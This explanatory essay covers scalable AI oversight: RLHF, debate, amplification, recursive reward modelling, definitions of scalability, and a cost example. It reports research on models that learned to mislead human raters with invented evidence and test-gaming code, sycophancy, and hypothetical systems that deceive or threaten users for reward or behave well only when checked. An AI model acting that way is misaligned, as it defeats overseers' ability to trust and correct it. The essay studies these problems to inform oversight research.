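# Must AI Oversight Methods Scale Indefinitely, or Is a Limited Range Enough?

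## What is AI oversight, and why might it stop working?

AI oversight means judging what AI systems produce, either to train the systems or to decide whether to trust them. The judge, called the overseer, can be a person, another AI model, or a person with AI help. In the simplest oversight method, a person reads an answer and marks it good or bad.

That works while the person can tell. AI systems keep taking on harder tasks, however, and the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate does not rise with them. The alignment researcher Jan Leike, in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, drew the two as lines on a graph and expected today's main training method to start failing about where they cross. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.)

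### Training from human feedback

Leike was referring to reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a sample of a model's outputs, often by picking the better of two. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because paying people to rate every output would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the first model over many rounds to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues call RLHF very effective when raters can tell good behaviour from bad.

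None of these steps measures whether an output is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: the true quality of an output, as experts without a time limit would judge it; the rating ordinary evaluators give in limited time; and the reward model's estimate of that rating. Training raises the estimate, but it improves true quality only to the extent that the three are correlated.

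Suppose an AI system writes an eighty-page report concluding that a new model behaves honestly. The charts are clear and the arithmetic is right. But the system saved its test in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test could see the name. The model therefore had a hint that it was being tested, so its good results are weak evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives this file name as an example of a mistake that a human researcher would be unlikely to make.

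A rater with an afternoon to check this report will probably approve it. The same rater might give a lower mark to a sound report that honestly concludes "inconclusive". Training on such marks doesn't remove the slip, and it may well strengthen the habit of drawing firm conclusions. Over time, the errors that raters catch become rarer, so a growing share of those left in the output are ones that nobody notices. Polished writing is no longer much of a guide to quality either. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science, in *Proof by intimidation* (2026), that bad mathematicians used to be recognizable by their bad writing, and that AI has made that signal unreliable.

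Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering set-ups, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65%. The trained models had learned to cite selective or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed the few simple tests evaluators tended to run.

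The models were small, the evaluators had little time, and in the programming task an automatic test replaced human ratings during training. The exact figures probably do not carry over to current systems. Still, the team used a standard RLHF procedure and did not set out to train a misleading model.

Human ratings are also less reliable than the procedure assumes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Raters also tend to favour answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) places this episode in a longer line of research on the problem. A reader can spot flattery much more easily than they can check the file name on page sixty of a technical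 report.

### Proposals for judging work that people cannot check alone

The term "scalable oversight" dates from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which gave the example of an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot's designers care how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A person with enough time could still have judged the work. By 2022 the emphasis had moved from people's limited time to their limited ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Scalable oversight now usually means the problem of judging AI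 outputs correctly when unaided people cannot, together with the methods proposed for it.

Many of these methods rely on checking work, which is often easier than producing it. In Leike's example, a person may never find a bug in a large code base, but can quickly confirm it if a second model points to the line and gives an input that triggers the bug. Four proposals recur in the literature.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge and training rewards the winner. With the eighty-page report, one system would defend the conclusion, the other would look for something like the file name, and the judge would only have to rule on that point. Debate depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

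*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones, several copies of the current AI system answer them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the system to produce the combined answer by itself. In the next round, the person works with copies of the improved system and can answer somewhat harder questions.

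*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, which repeats training from human feedback in stages. People first train AI assistants to do checks that people can evaluate themselves, such as whether a researcher ran an experiment correctly. They then use those assistants to help rate a more capable system, such as one that writes whole research papers.

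Weak-to-strong training does not make the judge any stronger. In their experiments, Burns and colleagues train a strong model on labels, some of them wrong, from a weaker model that stands in for the human overseer. They hope the strong model already understands the task well from its earlier training, so that the labels bring out this knowledge and the model does not simply copy the mistakes.

None of the four methods is established practice. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical and says it is too early to rank debate against recursive reward modelling for deployed systems. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) know of no documented case in which a leading AI company uses such protocols in production.

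Simpler forms of AI help have gone further. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes training in which AI feedback largely replaces human ratings of harmfulness, though the paper's wider hope for AI supervision depends on the supervisor's capability keeping pace with that of the system it supervises. Written critiques from AI models help people find flaws in summaries and code. The critiques sometimes include invented problems, according to the survey of earlier work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

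### A correct signal and good behaviour

Even if one of these methods worked perfectly and every report in training received the correct mark, developers would not yet know how the system behaves on work unlike anything in its training.

A system that has learned to report accurately would get the same training scores as one that has learned to do so only when someone can check. The two would differ only on tasks the overseer can't evaluate, where the difference would also be hardest to see. In his talk, Leike raised the worry that a system might understand better than its overseers which tasks they can evaluate, and treat the rest as unsupervised. Behaviour can also go wrong for more ordinary reasons. Leike and colleagues use the term "reward-result gap" for cases where the reward is right but the behaviour is still wrong, for example because training stalled or the system explored too few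 options.

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling are attempts to improve the signal. Weak-to-strong training relies on generalisation, the way behaviour learned on some examples carries over to others. In practice the two problems are hard to separate. Bowkis and colleagues observe that nobody can directly measure whether good behaviour has carried over to a task without being able to evaluate performance on it, so a better oversight method would also help with generalisation.

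### Human level and uneven capability

An AI system is at human level on a task when it does the task about as well as skilled people do. The phrase is vague because people's abilities differ so much. Bowman and colleagues gave five participants difficult exam questions, expecting all of them to do worse than the study's AI model. Working without help, one participant scored 84% and beat the model, compared with 57% for the other four.

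"Slightly superhuman" here means better than skilled people at most relevant tasks, but not so far ahead that people with AI help cannot follow the work. The term describes the capability gap, which is how much more capable the overseen system is than its overseer. Good tools can narrow this gap without any change to the system.

Every AI system is better at some tasks than others. When a computer can score the result, as in the board game Go or in code that comes with tests, developers can generate as much accurate feedback as they can pay for. For other tasks they depend on human judgement, which is slow and sometimes wrong. Bowkis and colleagues call tasks without clear criteria for success "fuzzy". One example is deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model's honesty. Capability will probably grow at different rates on the two kinds of task.

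*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports a small test in which a model's output passed a machine check without doing what the user asked. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true statement about a cubic polynomial with a faulty proof, and asked it to rewrite the argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each logical step. The model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, instead of translating the faulty argument. A user who took the successful check as a verdict on the original argument would have wrongly concluded that it was valid.

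### What people can and cannot check in late 2026

Something similar is happening in research mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the help of Anthropic's model Claude, and the proof is 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checking program checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes.

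People had only a small, manageable part of the checking to do. Experts had vetted the theorem's short statement, and they had reason to trust the checking programs. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that the core of such a program is compact and that programmers have written versions in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The mathematician Daniel Litt considers the proof extremely likely to be correct but says that no human understands it yet, as quoted in ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026).

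Prose is harder to check. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. The proof came as a long paper with accompanying Lean code. The code settles the theorem, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the paper does not match it. On page 95 the paper states a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the code requires five. They argue that mathematicians still have to check the written argument themselves because the machine verification does not cover it, though they do not say that the paper is wrong.

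In October OpenAI announced another result, on the mathematical foundations of Yang-Mills theory in physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and the company is withholding it while a committee of five physicists tries to confirm that it is correct, the Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

In software, the problem is mostly the volume of AI output. Bodkin and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and quote an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more. They expect the volume to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. This is the same problem of cost raised in 2016, now inside the companies that build the systems.

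A proof checker like Lean can't verify the report on the new model's honesty, because nobody can state "this model is honest" as a theorem. Much of AI safety research consists of conclusions that proof checkers can't verify for the same reason.

### Two positions

Researchers disagree about whether oversight methods must work for AI systems of any capability. Those who think they must argue that AI systems will keep improving, so a method that fails at some level of capability will eventually leave people without a reliable check. Leike and colleagues took this position in 2018, when they wrote that a solution that does not scale along with AI systems can only be a stopgap.

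The other position is that oversight only needs to work up to somewhat above human level, because that would already let people get much useful work from AI, possibly including the research needed to align later systems. Leike leaned this way in his talk, agreeing that being able to judge what people can evaluate with one layer of AI help "would get us very far".

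## What should it mean for an oversight method to scale?

Researchers on both sides of this disagreement talk about "scalable" oversight, but they do not all mean the same thing by the word. *Scalable AI control*, an undated essay by Paul Christiano, probably from 2015 or 2016, gives an early and demanding definition. Christiano later co-wrote the papers proposing debate and amplification. By "AI control" he meant getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities. Researchers now mostly use the phrase more narrowly, to mean preventing harm from a system that may be misaligned. Oversight is one way of pursuing Christiano's aim, so his definition of "scalable" applies to oversight methods too.

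### Christiano's definition

Christiano calls a technique scalable if it keeps working, and preferably works better, as AI systems become more capable. He ruled out techniques that will eventually break down or that need continuous innovation to keep pace with AI. His companion piece, *A possible stance for AI control research*, gives the example of approaches that depend on reliable feedback from users, as RLHF does.

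Christiano supplied two clarifications that the definition needs. The first is that calling a technique scalable means little without naming the improvements in AI under which it should keep working, because AI does not advance along a single line called "capability". He wanted to begin with simple, foreseeable improvements, such as faster computers, better optimisation methods and richer types of model. Researchers could then widen the range, eventually trying to cover developments nobody had anticipated.

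He described an especially clear test for systems that learn from explicit feedback. Such systems get better at obtaining whatever reward their training offers, and the limit of that progress is a system that always chooses the output with the highest reward. The test is whether the technique still works on that system, or whether it depended on the system being too weak to exploit the reward's flaws.

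RLHF with an unaided rater fails this test. A system at the far end of the capability range, if asked for the eighty-page safety report, would write whatever the rater was most likely to approve, regardless of what the experiments had shown.

The test rests on two assumptions that Christiano stated. The first is that reinforcement learning, broadly understood, will remain the dominant way of building AI. He called this plausible but unlikely, and it has held up better than he expected. The second is that nobody will get better at designing rewards. He thought this implausible but assumed it to draw attention to the problem of designing them.

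Christiano also clarified how much extra work a technique may need, since few methods carry over to a very different setting without modification. He was happy with a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or that took a fixed amount of work to apply to each new problem. He objected to techniques that relied on people in the future to discover new insights, or to do an amount of work that is unknown or large compared with all AI research.

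An oversight method has indefinite scalability if it works at every level of AI capability without new insights. Bounded scalability is a looser standard that requires only that the method work up to some level of capability.

### The reward button and the imitated driver

Christiano gave two examples of techniques that do not scale. In one, a user asks an AI system for things and, when satisfied, presses a button that gives it a reward. Suppose the system plans parties. Once it is better at planning parties than the user is at judging them, the reward pushes it towards plans that look good to the user, which may differ from plans that would turn out well. Since the system pursues only the reward, it may also deceive or threaten the user to get the button pressed.

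But if the same system's own income depended on party planning, it would use all its skill to throw the most profitable party. Christiano defined the control problem as this gap between how well an AI system can serve people's values and how well it can pursue other values. With the reward button, the gap widens as the system improves.

The other example is a car that learns by copying a human driver. People take hundreds of milliseconds to respond to brake lights, even when they expect the car in front to slow down. A system trained to predict what the driver will do also learns this delay, and better learning only makes it copy the driver more exactly. But a system trained on the goals of driving, such as arriving quickly without crashing, can find better ways to drive.

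Unlike the reward button, the copied driver never turns against anyone. It fails because it falls behind, and people who want good driving will buy something else. Oversight methods can fail this way too. If a company approved only the outputs that its reviewers fully understood, the check might remain reliable forever while the approved work became a smaller and smaller part of what the AI system could do.

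### Why ask for so much?

Christiano set this standard even though he guessed that doing nothing would scale to the AI progress that actually occurs. He expected people to be good at building AI systems that do what they want by the time they were good at building AI systems that do anything. If so, no separate work on control would be necessary.

Christiano compared himself to an engineer designing safety features for a car. The engineer does not stop work on the assumption that the finished car will include all reasonable precautions, because the job is to think of those precautions, which means imagining cars that lack them. In the same way, Christiano studied unfavourable paths of progress to find work that would make them less dangerous, without predicting that any of them would happen.

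The admission also shows that whether a method scales depends on the path AI development takes. Doing nothing succeeds on the path Christiano expected but fails on the one where systems become perfect maximisers of a flawed reward. Two people with different futures in mind can therefore agree on every fact about an oversight method and still disagree about whether it scales.

The demand for scalability was appealing partly because it gave researchers something to work on. When Christiano wrote, AI systems were too weak for the control problem to cause visible trouble, but researchers could try a technique on existing systems and then ask which of its assumptions would fail as those systems improved. He preferred this to organising research around a long-term vision of safe AI, because researchers who doubted the vision had no agreed way to settle the argument.

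In later writing, Christiano added three reasons. First, people easily become too optimistic about when a limited method will break down, and holding themselves to the higher standard guards against this. Second, if AI takes over much of AI research, capabilities could change quickly, and a method that already covers the new systems would be valuable. Third, a method that constantly needs repair forces developers to choose between spending on alignment and spending on capability. He accepted that modest ongoing repairs would be tolerable, but thought it hard to know in advance that they would be modest.

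One objection is that there may be no method that meets this standard. Christiano replied that he saw no fundamental obstruction, and that if there was one, understanding it in detail would leave people better prepared. This is a good answer for someone choosing a research project, but it is less useful to a company that must decide next month how to check the systems it already has, because it has to compare the methods available. Christiano's reasons support searching for methods without a limit and being suspicious of claims to know where a method's limit lies, but they do not show that a method with a limit is useless below it.

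### From foreseeable progress to arbitrary power

Christiano made the demand stricter as he developed his research programme. His slides *Scalable AI control* (2017) start from a "benchmark AI", the system developers could build from the available ingredients if they ignored alignment. The task is to use the same ingredients to build an aligned system that is nearly as efficient as the benchmark. Both its alignment and its relative efficiency should hold as the ingredients improve. Otherwise, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment.

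This brings in the performance of rivals, which the essay only touched on with the copied driver. Christiano later made the condition on cost more precise. He would count a strategy as a success if the share of resources spent on alignment falls towards zero as AI systems grow more powerful. A method whose cost rises as fast as total spending on AI would not qualify, however reliable it was.

*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, written later by a supporter of the programme, describes the goal as letting people build "arbitrarily powerful" assistants that are competitive with unaligned alternatives and only try to help their operators. Christiano endorsed the FAQ as a reasonable representation of his views. Its goal has no upper limit on power, whereas the essay proposed that researchers start with simple, foreseeable kinds of progress.

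In other respects the goal is modest. The assistants only need to give a great deal of help to people who want to prevent wars or make centuries of progress in philosophy, as a team of a thousand competent people working for ten years might, rather than achieve these things themselves. The FAQ listed as a major open problem how to get an AI system to describe its own thinking in terms people can understand. It also acknowledged that the willingness to accept correction, on which the whole scheme depends, might not be learnable.

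One scenario in the FAQ shows why the assistants must be competitive. Two countries are racing to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Both know the danger, but neither will accept a weaker system than its rival's. If aligned systems are just as powerful as unaligned ones, both countries can use them and stay in control. The assistants then help negotiate a treaty, and researchers solve the deeper problems of AI safety during the peace that follows.

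In that story, the assistants have to keep up with whatever the rival country might build until there is a treaty, which does not require unlimited power. Competition is therefore a reason to want an oversight method that works for very powerful assistants, though how powerful is uncertain. If a treaty or some other restraint came early, a method with a limit would be enough. "Arbitrarily powerful" is a cautious way to cover the case where nobody knows when the race will stop.

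### Planning for the next several scales

Google DeepMind, one of the companies building the most capable AI systems, has adopted a weaker criterion. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe the company's plan for preventing AI from seriously harming humanity. They say the plan should cover capabilities that could plausibly arise over "the next several scales", as developers put more computing power and research into AI, but does not need to be robust to arbitrarily capable systems. They leave more powerful systems for later.

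As an example, they imagine a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They do not expect progress to stop there, because they have found no principled argument that it would. Their oversight plans therefore have AI systems help people with the judging. But they leave new risks from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to future work.

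Their main reason is an assumption they call approximate continuity. They expect general capabilities to grow fairly smoothly, without large sudden jumps, as developers add computing power, data and research effort. Developers can then test their methods on each generation of systems and discover mistaken assumptions. The criterion depends on approximate continuity, which not everyone accepts.

Shah and colleagues also consider it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030. Some approaches might offer more general theoretical guarantees, but it is unclear whether they would be ready by then. The team therefore focuses on measures that developers could quickly add to current training methods, even if those measures have "rough edges".

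The paper allows for sudden improvements in AI abilities, so long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. For example, a model should not go in one step from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably, and a surprise should affect one narrow ability rather than all of them at once. The harder progress is to predict, the wider the safety margin developers need. To satisfy this criterion, an oversight method would have to work even if next year's system turned out stronger than expected.

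The assumption of continuity relates capability to the resources that go into AI, but does not limit how fast those resources grow. If AI systems come to do most AI research, "several scales" could pass in very little time. Shah and colleagues accept this and expect that safety work will need AI help to speed up similarly. Their plan then depends on someone producing the next oversight method before the current one stops working. Christiano objected to a similar reliance on insights that nobody has yet.

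The weaker criterion limits only the range of AI systems for which the method must work. For each output, the aim is still a judgement as good as one from a person who understood all of the system's reasons for producing it and could reflect without limit. This aim is equally ambitious for weak and very strong systems. DeepMind wants to come close to it for the systems it expects to build soon, and does not yet ask whether the same techniques would come close for much later ones.

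### Scaling as a degree of confidence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* treats scaling as something people can want more or less of. It lists six components of any goal in AI safety. Three describe the system: what it can do, what it must not do, and what work people can actually get out of it. Another, competitiveness, compares the techniques for building it with the available alternatives. The last two are verification, which is how confident people want to be that all this is true, and scaling, which is how confident they want to be that the same techniques would also work on more capable models.

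Carlsmith drops that last requirement for the goal he is most interested in, writing that, strictly speaking, no scaling is necessary. He still asks for techniques that work on a system vastly better than people at practically every kind of thinking, which is far above what "slightly superhuman" means here. He just doesn't require assurance that they will work on systems beyond that level.

He relaxes the demand for competitiveness in a similar way. A careful developer's methods only have to be competitive enough, given its actual rivals, that no less careful developer causes an AI takeover first. They can be less competitive than having no safety measures at all.

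Carlsmith's later essay *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* names the stricter standards. "Safety at all scales" means being able to safely build even the most powerful AI systems that are physically possible. "Fully competitive safety" means being able to do so while keeping up with extremely reckless rivals. He requires neither, arguing that people today should not try to think through every challenge of building such systems or assume that one set of techniques must work at every level. They would do better to get help from the first safe superintelligent systems. If those systems tried their hardest and reported that they could see no safe way to go further, people working alone would not have found one either.

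This is a strong reply to anyone who wants the whole problem solved in advance. But it depends on the first systems being safe and honestly trying to help, which is what oversight is supposed to establish. It also depends on people being able to stop if the answer is no. Carlsmith points out that a developer could solve the problem in his sense and still be too late, because a more reckless rival was already too far ahead.

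### Oversight as a trade between quality and cost

All these criteria concern how capable a system an oversight method can handle. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification paper, has argued that people who think about scalable oversight this way often neglect its more central use. They usually have in mind an extremely powerful AI system whose actions have properties too subtle for anyone to grasp. He is more concerned with systems that take too many actions for people to assess them all, even though people could assess any one of them given enough time.

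When an AI system submits a change to a company's software, for instance, reviewers can read the code, run the tests and review everything the system did. They might reach a reliable verdict after a week, but if the system submits a thousand changes a day, they have only minutes for each one. In this situation, a better oversight method gives better judgements for the same money, or equally good ones for less.

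Shlegeris recognises that the distinction hardly matters for actions of unlimited subtlety, where checking one action could cost more than the whole AI project. But he expects much of the danger to come from early systems that are not much smarter than people. A company that spent its entire budget investigating one suspicious action by such a system could almost certainly work out whether the action was harmful, but it might not be able to with the budget it would actually set aside for each action.

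Shlegeris also distinguishes a shortage of judgements from a delay in getting them. A company may be able to afford every review it needs and still have AI agents waiting idly for approval. The right budget for each judgement may also change. If larger models learn more from each example, developers might train them on far fewer ratings and spend much more on each one.

Amodei and colleagues raised this concern about cost in 2016, and it fits many of the cases that people use to motivate the newer methods. Shah and colleagues, for example, describe a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers could check it given a very long time, or much faster if a second AI system pointed out the flawed lines. Whether the second system makes the review possible or just less expensive depends mostly on how much the company was prepared to pay the lawyers.

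### Five questions in place of one

Much of this disagreement comes from using "scale" to cover several questions. It helps to ask separately how far a method reaches, how steeply its performance declines, what resources it requires, how much new work each step needs, and whether anyone knows where its limit is.

A method's limit is the highest capability level at which it still meets the required standard of reliability. The FAQ calls for methods with no limit. DeepMind wants the limit to lie beyond the next several scales, and Carlsmith wants it beyond the first superintelligent systems. Each of these demands also needs to specify the standard. A method that catches nine serious errors in ten may be good enough for choosing which experiments to run next but far too unreliable for deciding whether to give an AI system access to a power grid.

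Two methods with the same limit can decline very differently before they reach it. One might lose a little accuracy with every new generation of AI, while the other works almost perfectly until it suddenly fails. Christiano's phrase "just as well" allows for no decline, and the weaker criteria specify little about how a method may decline. The difference matters a lot in practice, because a gradual decline gives people some warning and leaves them with a partly useful method. Researchers have begun to measure how methods decline in small experiments.

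A company that doubles its budget per judgement can buy more expert time or more AI help, and so may be able to oversee a somewhat stronger system. Anyone who states a limit on a method's reach should therefore say what budget they assume. The trend in cost matters as well as the current cost. Christiano's condition that alignment's share of resources should fall towards zero concerns the trend, while Shlegeris discusses the budgets developers have now.

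Developers must also adapt a method to each new generation. Some of this work is routine, such as retraining the AI assistants that help with reviews. Developers can schedule routine work, and Christiano did not object to a fixed amount of it. The rest requires discoveries that developers can't schedule, such as finding out why reviewers have started to approve bad reports and inventing a remedy. DeepMind's criterion tolerates some discovery between generations, provided that it comes in time.

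Knowing a method's limit depends on the developers' evidence, which doesn't automatically improve when the method does. Carlsmith's last component, which measures confidence that techniques will carry over, concerns this knowledge, as does Christiano's warning about optimism. A low limit that developers know about may be safer than a high one they have only guessed, because they can plan to stop before reaching it.

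### An example with numbers

Suppose a company's AI systems write 2,000 safety reports a month, and 200 of them contain a serious flaw like the revealing file name. The company can spend $4 million a month on checking and wants to catch at least 90% of the flaws in the reports it checks. It can choose between two methods.

In panel review, specialists with AI assistants read each report, at a cost of $2,000 per report. In chain review, many AI checkers each examine a small piece of a report and pass doubtful points to people. Chain review costs $500 per report for the first generation of AI systems, and the price doubles with each new generation because the reports need more checkers. The last two columns show how many of the 200 flaws each method finds within the monthly budget. When the company cannot afford to check every report, it checks a random sample. All the figures are invented.

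| AI generation | Panel: flaws caught in checked reports | Panel: cost per report | Chain: flaws caught in checked reports | Chain: cost per report | Panel: flaws found on budget | Chain: flaws found on budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | $2,000 | 98% | $500 | 198 | 196 |
| 2 | 98% | $2,000 | 96% | $1,000 | 196 | 192 |
| 3 | 97% | $2,000 | 94% | $2,000 | 194 | 188 |
| 4 | 60% | $2,000 | 92% | $4,000 | 120 | 92 |
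| 5 | 20% | $2,000 | 90% | $8,000 | 40 | 45 |
| 6 | 5% | $2,000 | 88% | $16,000 | 10 | 22 |

Chain review has the greater reach under the 90% standard, which it meets up to generation 5, while panel review meets it only up to generation 3. If the company raises its standard to 95%, panel review still reaches generation 3, but chain review reaches only generation 2. The order reverses because chain review declines slowly from the start, while panel review hardly declines until it collapses after generation 3.

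At generation 4, panel review is well past its limit, yet it finds 120 flaws while chain review finds 92, because the budget covers chain review for only half the reports. If the company is going to use the unchecked reports anyway, panel review leaves fewer undetected flaws, 80 compared with 108.

If the company uses only reports that have passed a check, chain review is better because a smaller share of the reports it passes are flawed. If neither method rejects sound reports, panel review passes 1,880 reports, of which 80, or about 4%, are flawed. Chain review passes about half as many, 908, of which 8, or less than 1%, are flawed.

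Suppose that chain review also takes six months to adapt to each generation. If generations arrive a year apart, the company has a suitable version for the second half of each year. If they arrive every four months, the next generation is always out before the adaptation is finished. Christiano would probably accept six months of routine work, though he would object to a price that doubles with each generation. Neither method would meet his full standard, since even chain review is below 90% by generation 6.

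Finally, suppose the company has better evidence about panel review than about chain review. It has planted flaws in reports and given them to panels with fewer specialists and weaker assistants, to imitate the larger capability gap of later generations, so it knows roughly where panel review collapses. Its figures for chain review beyond generation 3 are only extrapolated from a trend. At generation 1, the company can accept panel review if it takes "the next several scales" to mean two more generations, but not if it takes the phrase to mean three. In Carlsmith's terms, a company at generation 3 can be confident that panel review will not carry over to the next generation, and can only hope that chain review will.

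Given these figures, the company might reasonably use panel review for the first three generations. It should spend that time finding out whether chain review catches 92% of flaws at generation 4, and whether it can be made cheaper.

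## Does any known method work without an upper limit?

Most of the mathematical work on this question concerns debate, because debate once seemed to have no upper limit. Following a single debate from start to finish helps show why.

### One path through a very large tree

Suppose an AI system called Alice claims there are 82,026 prime numbers below 1,048,576. The true figure is 82,025. A person with a calculator could test any one number, but there are more than a million of them.

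Irving and colleagues use prime counting to show how a second system, Bob, makes the check manageable. Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in the same way.

Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, 20 splits reduce the dispute to a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. The full tree of claims has about a million end points, or leaves, but the judge follows only one path through it, doing 20 additions and one test. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

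Doubling the range adds only one more split, so the judge needs about 40 splits for a trillion numbers. The judge's work grows with the depth of the tree, while the work being judged grows with the number of leaves. A far more capable system could therefore tackle a far larger problem while adding little to the judge's work.

Irving and colleagues hoped that ordinary arguments would behave similarly. The full reason for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints too large for anyone to read. But if two strong debaters each make their best argument at every step, the one branch they follow is evidence about the rest of the tree. In the same way, an amateur who watches one game between two Go professionals can learn which is probably stronger without understanding the moves.

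### What the theorems establish

Irving and colleagues make the idea precise using complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. They replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that reads a question q and some statements and answers yes (1) or no (0). H must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In this model, the debaters always make the best possible move.

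| What the judge reads | When the answer is yes | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) = 1 | P |
| The question and an explanation x | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| An explanation x and an objection y | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| A debate with polynomially many turns | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …: H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In the third row, Alice wins if there is an explanation that survives every objection Bob could raise. PSPACE, in the last row, contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A question 100 symbols long might need 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰. For any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will always reach the right answer if the debaters are perfect.

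The judge still has to be able to read whatever the debaters are disputing at each step. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes an everyday version of this difficulty in debates they ran between people at OpenAI in 2019. Each argument was limited to a few hundred characters, so a dishonest debater could stay vague. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases and the water spills over. The remaining ice did displace more water, but the ice and air together did not. The debater switched between these two meanings of "iceberg" depending on which part of the argument was under attack.

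The team's remedy was cross-examination. When a debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of that debater, and the opponent can question the copy later. The copy does not know which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked, so it has to commit to one meaning or risk contradicting another copy. The human debates could only approximate this because people cannot be copied, but AI models are easy to copy. Barnes and colleagues report that, for perfect debaters, cross-examination extends the problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even when the solution is far too long for the judge to read.

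*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob gives the address of one result that he says is wrong. The judge reads the address, the result and the operation's two inputs. For a computation with 2²⁰ (about a million) operations, the address takes 20 bits and the other three values take one bit each, so the judge can settle the dispute by reading 23 bits.

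All these results assume "unbounded" debaters, which have unlimited computing power. Bob always knows which half of the range contains the false count, even if working it out would take longer than the age of the universe. The results also assume a judge who follows the rules perfectly. Irving and colleagues called their theorem an analogy and did not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They took the theorem as a sign that debate might be limited only by how strong the debaters are and how well people can train them.

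Irving and colleagues were less sure about human judges. People tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, and some arguments rely on concepts the judge doesn't know. Irving's group thought there must be some threshold of judging ability above which debate works. Only experiments can settle whether people are above it.

### A flaw that nobody can find

The debates at OpenAI were such experiments. Two debaters argued before a judge about a physics problem that they understood well and the judge did not. One defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. In a typical problem, the judge had to decide what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Whenever a dishonest tactic worked, the team looked for a rule that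 would defeat it, such as cross-examination, which defeated vagueness.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a tactic they could not defeat, called an obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater presents a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't find the mistake, and the dishonest debater doesn't know where it is either.

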